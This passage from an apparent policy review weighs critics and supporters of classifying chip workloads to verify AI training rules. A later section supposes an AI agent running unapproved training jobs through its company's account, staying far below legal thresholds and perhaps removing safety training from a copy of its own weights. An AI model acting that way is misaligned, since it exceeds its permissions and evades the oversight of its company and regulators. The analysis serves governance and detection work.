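Supporters of classification argue that it discloses less than the alternatives. The readings Rahman and Tajdari use, for example, contain no code or data. They regard their results as a minimum, since a verifier with more sensors should do at least as well. Heim and colleagues argue that disguising a frontier run makes it less efficient, and that when a run costs tens of millions of dollars, the loss might make many disguises too expensive. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring would let the world keep using AI chips safely, whereas the other way to rule out prohibited training is to have no chips capable of it.

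Critics doubt that rules and treaties can rely so heavily on workload classification. Baker and colleagues see much of the problem as identifying which models, data and code a developer used, and a label such as "training" does not identify them. Reuel and colleagues list both workload classification and workload verification among the unsolved problems of AI governance. They also warn that governments could use hardware monitoring to spy on people who use chips legitimately.

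The two sides agree on more than this suggests, because hardly anyone proposes to punish a company based on a classifier's label. Heim and colleagues would follow a suspicious result with an investigation, and Seferis and Fist with an inspection. The classifier then has to be accurate enough to keep the number of inspections manageable, which is a lower standard than proof. Missed runs are a greater danger than false alarms, because an inspector who trusts the classifier will not visit a site it has cleared. The results on disguised training are therefore the stronger objection, and they support the critics when the suspect can invent a new disguise.

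### When the suspect is an agent

All four schemes assume that the rule-breaker would be a company, a customer or a state. If an AI agent misuses compute inside a company that follows the rules, the company is the victim and has a reason to look for the misuse. It can read the agent's code and data, compare the job with its approvals and look through its logs. Its security team can therefore do the detailed checks that Heim and colleagues considered impossible for a cloud provider without access to the customer's code. The company must still consider privacy if the cluster handles customers' data, but the agent has no commercial secrets that need protecting from the company.

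On a rented cluster, the cloud provider would see nothing to report unless the company told it which jobs were authorized. An agent that uses the company's account passes every identity check, and its jobs only slightly increase the usage of a customer that the provider already expects to use a lot of compute.

The legal thresholds are also far too high to catch small jobs. An unapproved job that took 13 GPU hours, like a typical reinforcement learning job in the Athanor campaign, would use about $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations on H100s at 34% utilization. That is 600 times below the draft treaty's approval threshold and six million times below the threshold in the US order. An agent would have to keep eight H100s busy for six weeks to reach even the treaty's threshold of $10^{22}$ operations. Yet a small job can be dangerous. Seferis and Fist point out that researchers have cheaply removed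 the safety training from models with public weights, and an agent might try the same with a copy of its own weights.

Several of the layers that Baker and colleagues propose would stop working against an AI agent. Whistleblowers and interviews are useful because a secret training programme needs staff who know about it. An agent may need no human accomplices, so there might be nobody who could report the activity or reveal it in an interview. The company would have to rely on technical evidence and its own records. Baker and colleagues treat these as the less mature part of their system when the suspect is a state, but a company can use them more easily because it controls the hardware.

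A company that finds such a job may not want to publicize it. Under the draft treaty, a government that discovered an unapproved training run above $10^{22}$ operations would have to halt and report it, no matter who started it. That duty would not cover the 13-hour job. Regulators would learn about most misuse of this size only if a separate rule required companies to report incidents with their agents, regardless of how much computation they used.
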